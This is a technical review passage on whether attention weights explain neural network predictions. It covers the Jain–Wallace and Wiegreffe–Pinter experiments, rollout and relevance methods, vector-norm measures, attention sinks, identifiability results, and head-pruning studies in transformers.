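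*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) illustrates the result with one of Jain and Wallace's question-answering examples. The text states that John travelled to the garden and that Sandra travelled to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. The network attended mainly to the second "garden". The search moved the weight to the first one, which is about John, and the output barely changed.

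The main exception was the diabetes task. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, and the search found only weights similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in the hospital notes are very reliable signs of diabetes, so the prediction fails without attention to them. For patients predicted not to have diabetes, very different weights gave almost the same output.

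### Why so many weights give the same output

The alternatives exist largely because of the arithmetic of averaging. In a two-class network, the final layer turns the average vector $c$ into a single score $\theta \cdot c$, and then into a probability. Since $c$ is a weighted average of the vectors $h_j$, its score is the same weighted average of the scores that the positions would receive separately:

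$$\theta \cdot c = \sum_j \alpha_j s_j, \qquad s_j = \theta \cdot h_j$$

Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 0 and 1. The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) give an average of 1, and so do the weights (0, 0, 1). The output is identical, even though the two sets of weights have no position in common and therefore diverge as much as possible.

In general, $n$ weights have to satisfy only two equations: they must sum to one and produce the required score. Unless all the positions have the same score, this leaves an $(n - 2)$-dimensional family of solutions. The film reviews in Jain and Wallace's data average 179 words, so a typical review has a 177-dimensional family of weights that all give exactly the same output.

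Each extra class adds an equation, so with $K$ classes the family generally has $n - K$ dimensions. Alternatives should therefore be scarcer when there are many possible answers. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling preserved the output much less well on questions about CNN news articles, the most open-ended of the tasks.

How far the weights can move depends on how the evidence is spread over the positions, not on the number of dimensions alone, because the weights must also stay non-negative. An output of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6, and the search accepts any output up to 0.02, which corresponds to about −3.9. If a recurrent encoder has carried negative sentiment through the review so that every position scores below −3.9, every possible set of weights qualifies.

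At the other extreme, suppose one position scores 10, all the rest score −2, and the network's score is 4. That position must then have a weight of 0.5. Any alternative that gives almost the same output must keep nearly half the weight there, which limits the divergence to about half the maximum. Positive diabetes cases may resemble this example.

Experiments with the encoder support this account. *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, reports that Mohankumar and colleagues also shuffled the attention weights in recurrent networks and found little change in the outputs. When they then trained the networks to make the vectors at different positions less alike, the attention weights became more faithful. The permutation test therefore partly measures how much the encoder has blended the words before attention is applied.

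### Weights are computed, not free

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with other measures of importance, but rejected their argument from alternative weights. They wrote that attention is "not a primitive", because a network computes its attention weights with a component that is trained together with all the others, and the components depend on each other. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and picked new weights separately for each document. They had not shown that any trained network would produce those weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter saw no reason to treat them as equally good explanations.

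Their other objection is that "existence does not entail exclusivity". People use attention scores as one explanation of an output, not as the only one. Other weights might have led to the same output, but the network still computed these. They add that a search unsurprisingly finds other combinations when there are 179 numbers to combine into one.

The objection works better against the search for alternative weights than against the shuffling. One carefully constructed alternative does little to discredit the original weights, because they can still explain the output even if other weights would have produced it too. But if 100 random arrangements all give much the same output, the weights probably made little difference on that document, regardless of which trained component produced them.

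In the slides for their paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter set three conditions for treating attention as a faithful explanation. The network should need attention to perform well, trained networks should not be able to vary their attention widely while making similar predictions, and the attention weights should be useful to a model that sees each word without its context. They devised four tests to check these conditions on six of Jain and Wallace's two-class tasks.

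### Equal weights and new random starts

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the networks needed attention by training versions that gave every position the same weight. They scored each network by F1, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
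| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| Business or world news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Learned attention weights made a clear difference on the diabetes task but almost none on news articles. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news tasks from the remaining tests. They kept the film-review sentences as a borderline case.

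Dropping these tasks is reasonable when the aim is to find out whether attention can ever explain a network. But a heat map for the hockey classifier would look no less convincing than one for diabetes. For people who use such maps, the result supports Jain and Wallace's warning and gives them a simple way to check whether the warning applies to their own network.

A divergence is also hard to judge without knowing how much attention weights vary between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained eight networks of the same design from different random starting points and compared their attention weights. The weights were surprisingly similar across the networks for film-review sentences, but varied fairly arbitrarily for patients without diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are therefore less remarkable.

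### A trained copy with different attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter then tried to construct the alternative that they thought Jain and Wallace's argument required, a whole trained network with the same outputs and different attention. For an original network $b$ and a new network $a$, training minimised

$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $\hat y$ stands for a network's class probabilities and $\alpha$ for its attention weights. The first term rewards matching the original's outputs. The second rewards attention that differs from the original's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_i \alpha_{a,i} \log(\alpha_{a,i}/\alpha_{b,i})$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Unlike the search, this training has to find one set of parameters that works for every document.

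The new network is a student distilled from the original, but the loss uses total variation distance instead of cross-entropy to compare their class probabilities.

| Task | Teacher's F1 | Student's F1 | Divergence | Average output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.015 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.014 |
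| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.036 |

For each task, the table gives the student with the highest F1 among those whose attention diverged from the teacher's by at least 0.4 on average. Wiegreffe and Pinter chose these students by their test results, so the scores may be slightly inflated. Even so, some students clearly have nearly the same outputs as the teacher but substantially different attention. This is direct evidence against the assumption behind many readable students, that models with matching outputs must also reason the same way.

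When training rewarded only matching outputs ($\lambda = 0$), attention tended to be similar too, with a divergence between 0.043 and 0.098.

How much a student loses by moving its attention even further depends on how much the network gained from attention on that task. On film reviews, where the network gained little, a student with a divergence of 0.691, almost the maximum, still had an F1 of 0.885, slightly better than the network with equal weights. On diabetes, where the network gained more, the F1 fell to 0.643 at maximum divergence, well below the 0.706 for equal weights.

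Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that, on most tasks, the outputs changed slowly as the divergence grew, which supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But they call Jain and Wallace's results a considerable exaggeration, because searching for separate weights for each document changed the outputs much less than the trained students did at a similar divergence.

Wen and colleagues later repeated the experiment on seven classification tasks. On film reviews, their student was 90% accurate with a divergence of 0.482. On AG News, where attention is hardly necessary, the divergence reached 0.664 with an average output change of only 0.009. They could not produce students with different attention for question answering and sentence pairs. This fits the finding that those tasks depend more on attention, although failing to find such a student does not prove that none exists.

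They also tested whether the vectors the students weighted heavily still carried the most information about the students' own outputs. The rank correlation between weight and information was at most 0.09 lower than in normally trained networks. A student's attention may therefore describe that student about as well as the teacher's describes the teacher. If so, the student shows that two networks can compute the same answers differently, but not that either network's attention weights misdescribe it.

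### The student's weights as a guide to a simpler model

The remaining test checks whether attention weights pick out useful words when a model has no access to their context. Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the recurrent encoder with a layer that processes each word separately. They fixed this model's attention weights before training, using a different set for each document, and trained only the other parameters. The scores are again F1.

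| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | IMDb | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Student with different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

Weights from the original network worked better than those the simple model learned itself, so they contain some information about which words matter. The students in this test were trained with a stronger push to make their attention differ from the original's. The IMDb student had a divergence of 0.615 and an F1 of 0.905, but a simple model using its weights reached an F1 of only 0.700. On both sentiment tasks, the student's weights worked worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the original network had learned something meaningful about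 the words, and that its weights and the student's are not interchangeable as explanations.

The exception is anaemia, where the student's weights worked as well as the original's. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest this is because the notes contain a few indicative words that are hard to avoid, and because the student's attention had moved less far from the original's. But the divergence was only slightly smaller, at about 0.58 compared with at least 0.61 on the other tasks.

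The test is good evidence that the original weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. It measures whether the weighted words are informative by themselves, whereas a recurrent network attends to vectors that may contain information from elsewhere in the text. A student could put most of its weight on the word "the" because its encoder has stored the answer in the vector at that position. The weights would be useless to a model given only the word "the", but they would correctly identify the vector the student used.

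### What an explanation has to do

By the end of this exchange, the two sides agreed on much of the evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative attention weights exist for trained networks and wrote that this should give pause to anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" in them. Jain and Wallace conceded that a network's own attention component might be unlikely to produce the weights they had found. They also conceded that an output might have several adequate explanations. In that case, they would want a model to highlight all of them, but they accepted that one sufficient explanation might satisfy others.

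The two pairs of researchers, Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter, still disagreed about what an explanation requires. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if an explanation only has to be plausible, a different account is no objection to it, and people should judge how good it is. If it has to show how the inputs determine the output, they agree that exclusivity is a sensible requirement. When a model can reach the same prediction with very different attention weights, those weights do not capture the relationship between its inputs and outputs. But they object that Jain and Wallace tested this on isolated weights rather than on trained models.

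An explanation that is correct but not the only one can mislead people who draw further conclusions from it. Suppose a hospital note mentions both insulin and high blood sugar, and either is enough for a classifier to predict diabetes. A heat map that highlights only "insulin" may correctly identify evidence that the network used, but a doctor who sees it may wrongly conclude that the prediction would have been different without that word. The map is not enough to predict what the network would do with a different note.

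In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) say that alternative attention weights exist but may not be as common as others had claimed. Because their results varied with the task and dataset, they warn against drawing one conclusion about attention for all cases and recommend testing each one.

### The debate since 2019

Later researchers questioned the assumptions on both sides. Bibal and colleagues report that Ju and colleagues strengthened the objection to manipulated weights, arguing that the manipulation is meaningless because a network with its weights replaced is not a trained model. Both sides had accepted agreement with other explanation methods as a test of attention. Neely and colleagues concluded that it should not be one, because they found that established methods agree only slightly with one another.

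Grimsley and colleagues argued that attention weights alone cannot causally explain a network's behaviour, because the link between the attention layer and the output cannot be isolated from the rest of the network. They proposed looking for other kinds of explanation, such as mathematical ones. Their objection to inferring causes from the weights is fair, but it need not rule out experiments that change the weights and measure the effect on the output.

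Brunner and colleagues showed that the attention weights in a transformer can be split into a part that has an effect and a part that does not, and called the first part "effective attention". The reason is similar to the one for classifiers. If each value has $d$ numbers, keeping the weighted average unchanged imposes $d$ equations, and keeping the sum of the weights at one imposes another. With 179 positions and values of 64 numbers, at least 114 dimensions remain in which the weights can change without affecting the average.

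Other researchers trained networks to attend to the words that people mark as important. Bibal and colleagues consider this promising because it can improve accuracy and produce explanations that people accept. The training is designed to make attention more plausible, so its faithfulness still needs a separate test. Networks can also learn attention weights that look innocuous while their predictions rely on information they should not use.

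Bibal and colleagues found the studies hard to compare because they used different tasks and networks and shared no definition of explanation. Bibal and colleagues also left open how to measure faithfulness. A year later, Chaszczewicz described the debate as ongoing and concluded that attention is not guaranteed to work as an explanation method for tasks in general.

Recent papers draw different lessons from the same experiments. Researchers who study whether attention explains a model's output have not reached a consensus, although *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025) claims they agree that it provides at least "an" explanation, if not "the" explanation. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) calls the question contested and recommends treating attention with care. It also cites an experiment by Akula and Zhu in which attention did not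 increase people's trust more than other methods did, although trust is not evidence of faithfulness.

*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) treats the trained copies as proof that explanations are not unique, and concludes that evaluating attention maps must focus on human judgement. That follows only if the aim is plausibility, because human ratings cannot test faithfulness.

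*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention need not be the only explanation. The paper's system predicts which laws apply to a court case. To check the explanations, the paper removes the sentences with the highest attention scores and records how the predictions change. This tests whether those sentences mattered, while allowing that other sentences could have supported the same prediction.

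Kadem and Zheng see Jain and Wallace's results as one reason researchers moved from looking at attention patterns to changing them. They take the results to show that several patterns can carry out the same computation, but the experiments established only that several patterns can produce the same output. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most of the debate concerned classifiers, and extends the question to language models that generate text one token at a time. Its method is to redistribute between 16% and 24% of the attention, confirm that the change took place, and then check whether the model's behaviour moves in the predicted direction.

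## Reading attention across the layers of a transformer

Most of the networks in the 2019 dispute had a single attention layer shortly before the prediction. BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 57,600 attention weights for a text of 20 tokens. Researchers have proposed several ways of combining these into one score per word, but the deeper the layer, the less the weight on a position measures attention to the word originally there.

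### From words to mixtures of words

Attention and the feed-forward network (the MLP), the two parts of a transformer layer, add to a token's vector instead of replacing it. Part of the vector therefore passes through unchanged via the residual connection, which the attention weights do not include.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much BERT mixes information from different tokens. They calculated how strongly the vector at each position responds to a small change in each input token, and expressed each response as a share of the total. After the first layer, the token that started at a position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the response there. The median fell to 14.4% by layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share than the original one at 30% of positions.

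Yet applying a simple linear mapping and then finding the nearest match among the words of the text recovered the original token for 93% of the vectors in the last layer. A vector can depend on many words and still contain enough information to identify the one it started from. A large attention weight on the position of "waste" in layer 10 may therefore reflect that word, its context or both.

The pattern of mixing also depends on what the network learned to do. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reports that Voita and colleagues found that networks trained to predict the next word gradually lose information about earlier input. Networks trained to fill in missing words, such as BERT, first lose some of each token's identity and then rebuild it in the final layers. Brunner and colleagues' recovery rates for BERT only decline with depth, so the two measures do not fully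 agree.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed tracing the weights back to the input words. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer to get one matrix of weights $W$. It then allows for the residual connection by assuming that half of each vector comes from attention and half from the same position in the layer below:

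$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}(W + I)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which gives each position a weight of 1 on itself. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers multiplies the weights along each path from an input word to the final vector, then adds up these products over all the paths.

Suppose a two-layer network classifies the phrase "not very good" from its final vector at "good", and the average weights are:

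| Layer and position | Weight on "not" | Weight on "very" | Weight on "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "not" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, "very" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Layer 1, "good" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2, "good" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A heat map of layer 2 would shade "very" and leave "not" almost white. For rollout, the layer 2 row becomes (0.05, 0.4, 0.55), and multiplying it by the adjusted matrix for layer 1 gives

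$$(0.05,\ 0.4,\ 0.55)\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.05 & 0.05\\ 0.3 & 0.6 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} \approx (0.22,\ 0.30,\ 0.48)$$

"Not" now has 22%, more than half of it through the vector at "very" (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12). But the result depends heavily on the assumed half-and-half split. Without the residual connection, "not" would have 58%.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the same weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each word to the final vector. In the example, the flows are more even, at 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70. Attention flow takes much more computation on long texts.

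Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They compared the attention scores with the effect of blanking out each word. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for the raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, but the raw weights of the first layer reached 0.69. When they used gradients for the comparison instead, rollout scored 0.54 and the first layer 0.53. In this small network, much of what rollout recovered was already visible in the first layer, where positions still stand for words. On a larger pretrained model that classifies film-review sentences, all the correlations with gradients were very low: 0.09 for raw weights in the last layer, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

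Rollout uses little besides the attention weights. It leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, treats all heads as equally important, and cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Its equal split between attention and the residual connection is also a guess. If attention adds a vector a tenth the size of the existing one, about 9% would be a more reasonable share for attention than 50%.

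Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout is also biased toward earlier tokens in networks where each token can attend only to itself and those before it. With three tokens, two layers and attention spread evenly over the available positions, rollout assigns 32% of the last token's attention to the first token and 24% to the second, only because more paths lead back to the first.

### Following the output backwards

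Rollout also produces the same map whichever class a person asks about. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, avoid this by starting at the output. They adapted relevance propagation, an older method that gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and passes it back through every component. Each unit $i$ divides its relevance $R_i$ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

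$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'i}}\, R_i$$

where $x_j$ is an input, $w_{ji}$ is its weight, and the sums include only positive contributions. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Residual connections make relevance difficult to divide because they add two quantities that may nearly cancel. If the quantities are 101 and −100, their sum is 1, and dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion to them would give 101 and −100. Chefer and colleagues instead divide it in proportion to their absolute values, which gives about 0.502 and 0.498. They use the same correction where the network multiplies attention weights by values.

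Finally, they compute a matrix for each layer $b$:

$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \text{mean}_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\big)^+$$

Here $R^{(b)}$ is the relevance of each attention weight and $\nabla A^{(b)}$ is how fast the class's output changes with that weight. The method multiplies them element by element, replaces negative results with zero and averages over the heads $h$. Like rollout, it then multiplies the matrices of all the layers together, so it assumes that the scores in successive layers combine by multiplication.

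Chefer and colleagues tested the maps with a version of the removal test. They masked pixels in photographs, starting with the most relevant in one run and the least relevant in another, and recorded an image transformer's accuracy. They also checked how well each map separated the object from its background. The first two columns give the area under the accuracy curve as a percentage.

| Method | Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Pixels correctly assigned to object or background |
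|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 67.84% |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 73.54% |
| Earlier, partial relevance method | 19.64 | 50.49 | 76.31% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 | 79.70% |

The new method did best on all three, although its lead over rollout was small when the least relevant pixels were removed first. For photographs of two objects, it also produced a separate map for each class. On film reviews, its top words were a closer match than those of the other methods to the words people had marked as reasons, but this tests how plausible an explanation is to people.

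A variation that used only the last attention layer, with no multiplication across layers, scored 18.01, 52.43 and 78.32%. Chefer and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage comes from combining relevance with gradients. The multiplication that rollout introduced seems to add little once each weight reflects its effect on the output.

A 2025 comparison by Eggen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The gradient-weighted attention they tested performed about as well as SHAP on film reviews, even though it takes a plain average over layers and heads and does not trace paths between layers. They also cite a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that attention flows can be Shapley values, the fair division of a total among contributors on which SHAP is based, but raw attention weights cannot. This favours flow only if the total being divided is the right one, and a fair division of attention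 flow does not explain a prediction that also depends on values and feed-forward layers.

Conserving relevance does not guarantee a correct explanation either. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the conservation rule is one of the assumptions that define importance in such a method. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their review, Mondal and Jagtap favour Chefer and colleagues' maps over rollout for images, but their reason, that rollout ignores residual connections, is wrong. Rollout gives those connections the assumed share of one half.

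### Weighting by the size of the vectors

A simpler repair keeps to one attention step but counts what each position adds. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) rewrite a head's output as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value at position $j$ after the head's share of the layer's output matrix has transformed it. Instead of the weight $\alpha_{ij}$, they use the length of the vector that enters the sum, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. A heavy weight on a short vector then counts for little.

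The two measures gave very different results for BERT. By weight, the most prominent tokens were full stops, commas and two artificial tokens, one for separating passages of text and one for classification. By length, all of these generally contributed little. BERT also produced shorter vectors for common words. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. A heat map of the weights therefore doesn't show one of the ways BERT reduces the influence of uninformative words.

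Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether vector lengths can be used to identify which source word a translation network matches with each translated word. They scored the matches in German-to-English translation by alignment error rate, which measures disagreement with a reference. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% when matching by attention weight and 25.0% when matching by vector length. Two programs designed for word alignment scored 28.4% and 21.0%. The best layer also had the largest average vector length, so the researchers could have found it without a reference.

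Those results required assigning each set of weights to the network's latest input word. Researchers usually assigned the weights to the next word, which the network was about to produce. When the network is choosing the word "student", for example, its latest input is "a". Early layers attend to the German word for "a", and only later layers attend to the German word for "student". Under the usual assignment, the best error rates were 47.7% by weight and 41.4% by length. A person using it could misread an early layer by a whole word, even if the layer's weights perfectly recorded what it matched.

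Length is also an incomplete measure, because it doesn't account for direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel in the sum, yet both score highly. A long vector may also point in a direction that later layers don't use.

### Attention sinks

Many transformers put a large share of their attention on a token that seems irrelevant to the text. In language models, this is often the first token, whatever that token is. Xiao and colleagues named this pattern the attention sink.

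Attention to the start of a text can distort averages badly. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* reports how attention declines with distance in several language models. GPT-2's average weight at 95 tokens back was about 9% of its level at 5 tokens back. At 100 tokens back, it jumped to 85% of that level, and a small LLaMA model's average rose to 3.7 times its own level at 5 tokens back. Because of the sampling, some of the positions 100 tokens back were at the start of the text, and the paper excludes that distance from its analysis.

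The usual explanation begins with the softmax, which forces a head's weights to sum to one. A head that attends to the objects of verbs, for example, must still put its weight somewhere when the text has none. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, Clark and colleagues proposed that BERT then attends to the separator token as a way of doing nothing, because changing the weights on that token hardly affected BERT's predictions.

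Vector lengths support this. Across BERT's heads, the attention weight on the separator and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that attend to the separator more tend to give it a shorter vector, which limits its contribution to their output. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. For example, if 90% of a head's attention weight falls on a vector of length 0.1 and the rest on vectors of length 1, the head's output has a length of at most 0.19.

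This evidence concerns the separator token in BERT, and first-token sinks may also have other causes. But the first token would suit the same purpose, because it is the only token that every position can attend to in a model that reads from left to right.

If this explanation is correct, a head that could switch itself off would not need a sink. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest designing attention that can collect almost nothing from its input. One way to do so is to add a constant to the denominator of the softmax:

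$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{e_j}}{1 + \sum_k e^{e_k}}$$

With ten positions that all score −5, the ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.1. This version gives them a combined weight of about 0.06, so the head contributes little without putting its weight on an irrelevant token. A heat map of such a head would be nearly blank, which would show its behaviour more accurately than a dark square on the first token.

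### When different weights give the same head output

A sink is an extreme case of attention weight that has no effect. Brunner and colleagues worked out how much of any set of weights can have no effect. They call weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and they prove that weights are generally not identifiable when the text has more than $d + 1$ tokens, where $d$ is the number of values per position in a head. For BERT, $d$ is 64, so the threshold is 65 tokens.

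The same counting argument showed that single-layer classifiers have many solutions, but here the proof must also keep the weights non-negative. Softmax weights are always positive, so they can move at least slightly in every direction that leaves the output and their sum unchanged. They can hardly move when nearly all the weight is on one position.

If four positions have the values (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the attention weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0, 0.3, 0.3) both give the output (0.4, 0.4). Every later layer then receives the same numbers, so the prediction is the same.

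Brunner and colleagues' effective attention subtracts the part of the weights that cancels out in the sum. In the example, the effective weights are (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0), which produce the same output. They can't be read as shares because they no longer sum to one and one is negative. In BERT, effective attention removed the separator's peak in the middle layers, which agrees with the evidence from vector lengths. But for texts of up to 64 tokens, it is normally identical to ordinary attention, even where a heavy weight falls on a tiny vector, whereas vector lengths work for texts of any length.

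*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition of alternative attention weights, which makes them harder to find. A different set of weights counts only if the head's first stage, which turns queries and keys into weights, could produce it. This is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that attention weights are computed and can't be set freely. Brunner and colleagues proved that the output does not determine the weights, but they did not prove that the head could have computed the alternatives.

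### Correct networks with uninformative patterns

Training can produce attention patterns unrelated to any obvious solution, even when researchers don't insert alternative weights. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that predict the next bracket in sequences such as "( [ ]", where only a round bracket can close next. A person would keep a stack of open brackets and look at the latest one. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do this, with most of their weight on the last unmatched bracket.

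The main theorem concerns transformers with two layers. It assumes that the first layer's output at each position depends only on the type and nesting depth of the bracket there, that nesting has a maximum depth, and that every bracket contributes something to the second layer's attention. It also assumes that the network makes the best possible predictions for sequences of every length. Such a network must satisfy a balance condition. Apart from a component that the next normalisation step removes, each opening bracket and its match must cancel:

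$$\alpha_{open}\,v_{open} + \alpha_{close}\,v_{close} = 0$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention weight and $v$ the value.

The proof works by inserting more and more matched pairs into a sequence, without changing which bracket may close next. If each pair left a small remainder, enough pairs would outweigh the contribution of the unmatched bracket, and the network would eventually make mistakes.

The condition leaves the weights very free, and even equal weights on all positions can satisfy it. Let the opening round bracket have the value $a$, and the two square brackets $b$ and $-b$. Ignoring a start token that the network also needs, the average over "( [ ]" is

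$$\tfrac{1}{3}(a + b - b) = \tfrac{1}{3}a$$

The values of matched brackets cancel, so only the unmatched bracket remains, and the feed-forward layer can identify its type from the result. Wen and colleagues prove that a network with uniform attention can solve the task at any length, given a large enough feed-forward part. Its attention heat map would be an even grey, although its predictions depend on one particular bracket.

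They then trained two-layer networks with one head each, using two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the networks were at least 97% accurate on sequences like those in training, but most had attention patterns that did not look like a stack. For one test sequence, the average squared difference between the patterns of networks with different random starts was 2.27, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer to provide only bracket type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24. A more constrained design can therefore make patterns much more repeatable, although most of these patterns still did not look like a stack.

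The trained networks' accuracy fell on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, and networks that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse. Training that encouraged balance improved accuracy on long sequences. The relationship between weights and values was thus the useful quantity for predicting a network's behaviour, and a picture of the weights alone does not show it.

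Another theorem extends this warning to single weight matrices. Removing connections from a much larger random transformer can produce an approximation of either of two different smaller transformers, and with high probability any chosen matrix can be identical in both versions. Inspecting that matrix would not reveal which function the network computes.

These theorems show that uninformative patterns can exist in correct networks, but they don't establish how common such patterns are in language models. Wen and colleagues accept that interpretable patterns can emerge, and that their results do not contradict research that traces a whole circuit in a particular model. They criticise inferring an algorithm from a recognisable pattern in a single head. A head that attends to the last unmatched bracket may well be part of a stack-like solution, but confirming this requires checking what values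 the head carries and how later layers use them.

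## Testing what attention heads do by changing them

To test whether a network uses a head the way its attention pattern suggests, researchers change the head and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

Before such experiments were common, researchers looked for heads with recognisable patterns. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested whether each of BERT's 144 heads linked grammatically related words, by pairing each word with the other word to which the head gave the most attention weight. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word two places to the left. Another linked words such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy. No head did well across all grammatical relations, and the best got 34.5% right, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

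Luck is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 86.8% against 40.0%, even though one of 144 heads might match a given relation by chance. But the match doesn't show whether BERT's predictions depend on the matching head.

### Removing, patching and blocking

Three kinds of intervention can test this:

- **Removing a head** replaces its output with zeros or with its average over a set of reference inputs. This tests whether the rest of the network can manage without it. Zeros can disrupt later layers that rely on the head's usual average, whereas the average removes only what varies from input to input.
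- **Patching** replaces a head's output on one input with its output on another, such as the same sentence with different names. If the prediction changes, the head carries information that differs between the two inputs. In path patching, only chosen later components receive the replacement, which separates a head's direct effect on them from its effects through other heads.
- **Blocking attention** sets the weight from one position to another to zero. If the prediction changes, the later position relied on reading the earlier one directly. If it does not change, the information may have arrived through positions in between.

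A small effect is hard to interpret. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two components do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both may change a lot. A large effect can also mislead, because an intervention may give later layers combinations of numbers that never occur in normal use.

### How many heads a network needs

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from an English-to-French transformer by setting their outputs to zero. Of the 96 heads that process the source sentence, only 8 significantly changed the translation score when removed one at a time, and removing 4 of those raised it. In a BERT model trained to compare sentences, they could reduce any one layer to its best head without a statistically significant loss of accuracy. The translation model was less robust in one layer, the last one that attends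 from the translation to the source, where keeping a single head lowered its BLEU score by 13.56 points, from 36.05 to 22.49.

To remove heads from the whole network, Michel and colleagues ranked them by

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,\text{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\, \text{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

where $\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the output of head $h$ on input $x$ and $L$ is the loss. Multiplying an output by its gradient estimates how much the loss would change without that output. Starting with the lowest scores, they could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation network and 40% from BERT before performance dropped sharply. Many heads that the networks could spare individually were therefore not dispensable together.

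Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads, using trainable gates to switch them off. An English-to-Russian network lost only 0.15 BLEU points when 38 of its 48 encoder heads were removed. Michel and colleagues did not retrain their networks, which may explain part of the difference. The heads that Voita and colleagues removed last tended to be specialised, often with a recognisable linguistic role. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that a network needs roughly one head for each hidden feature it has to detect and can lose the rest.

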